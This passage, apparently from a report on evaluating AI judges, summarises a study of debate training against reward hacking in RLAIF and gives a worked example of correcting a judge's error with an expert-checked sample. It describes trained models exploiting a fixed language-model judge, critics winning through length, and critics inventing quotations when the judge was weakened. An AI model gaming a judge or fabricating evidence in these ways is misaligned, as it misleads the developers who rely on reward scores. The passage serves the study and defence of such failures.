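A judge might also make fewer errors if it first read an argument against the answer. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, using reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a language model acts as the judge. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on competition-style maths problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge that didn't see the correct answers. In the ordinary version, the judge read a solution and voted eight times on whether it was right, and the reward was the share of votes in favour. In the debate version, the model being trained also played a critic, which wrote a short argument against the solution before the vote. The critic's reward was the share of votes against.

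Without the critic, the reward kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell. The judge's verdicts became less related to whether the solutions were correct, and its written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With the critic, the link between verdicts and correctness stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak of 74.7%. Accuracy peaked at 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers, so debate recovered about 45% of the difference between those two.

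The stability matters more than the two-point gain in peak accuracy, because a developer without correct answers can't tell when to stop training. But part of that stability may come from slower training. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter in the debate runs, and only about half of each batch trained the model to solve problems. Plotting accuracy against distance from the base model, rather than training steps, would help show how much of the stability comes from slower training.

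The critic also needed a word limit. In early experiments without one, critiques grew long, their length swayed the judge, and the critic won on almost every problem. Limits of 50 to 150 words fixed this but left less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably leads players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. When they weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning, critics began inventing quotations from the solutions they attacked. Adding a third turn, in which the solver replied to the critic, then improved both the judge's verdicts and accuracy.

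A simpler reward, based on which of two solutions the judge preferred, did worse. In a preliminary test, the model learned to exploit it faster than the ordinary reward because the judge chose partly on grounds other than correctness, even though a correct solution could expose a wrong one beside it. The reasoning-judge experiments suggest the same. When Liu and colleagues trained the Llama model against a judge that compared pairs, it scored 86% on Arena-Hard's harder prompts, compared with 39% for the model trained against a judge that scored answers singly. The pairwise judge was also larger, so the pairwise format may not explain the whole difference. Still, a pairwise win rate deserves extra suspicion when the training reward was pairwise too.

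Kenton and colleagues also found that exploits carry over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill does. The model trained on correct answers earned much more reward on its training problems than on new ones, but the difference was small for models trained against the judge. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses may be similar across questions, while each problem needs its own mathematics. This helps explain why testing on new prompts doesn't reveal reward hacking.

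All of this work was in mathematics, where a critic can often point to a definite flaw in an argument. Debate may help less with advice or essays, where it is harder to tell a sound objection from a persuasive one.

### Testing the reference judge on a sample

An evaluator who has to use a reference judge can measure how its error changes between the base model and the trained model if someone can establish the truth for a sample of answers. Suppose the judge passes 60% of the base model's answers and 70% of the trained model's, a gain of 10 points. Experts with access to sources check 100 answers from each model and find that the judge's pass rate was 5 points too high for the base model and 12 points too high for the trained one. The judge's error has grown by 7 points, so the corrected gain is 3 points.

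If the judge and the experts disagree on a quarter of the 200 sampled answers, that correction has a standard error of about 7 points, and the corrected gain could easily be zero. The experts' marks on those answers would have estimated the gain about as precisely on their own, so using this judge saves no work. If they disagreed on only 5% of the sample, the standard error would be about 3 points, and the judge's scores on the answers the experts didn't mark would be useful.

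The sample used to test the judge has to include the trained model's answers. Testing the judge only on the base model's answers, or on a public benchmark, would have found the 5-point error but missed the 12-point one. The evaluator also needs a new sample after each training run, because the next run may produce many answers of a kind the judge has hardly seen.
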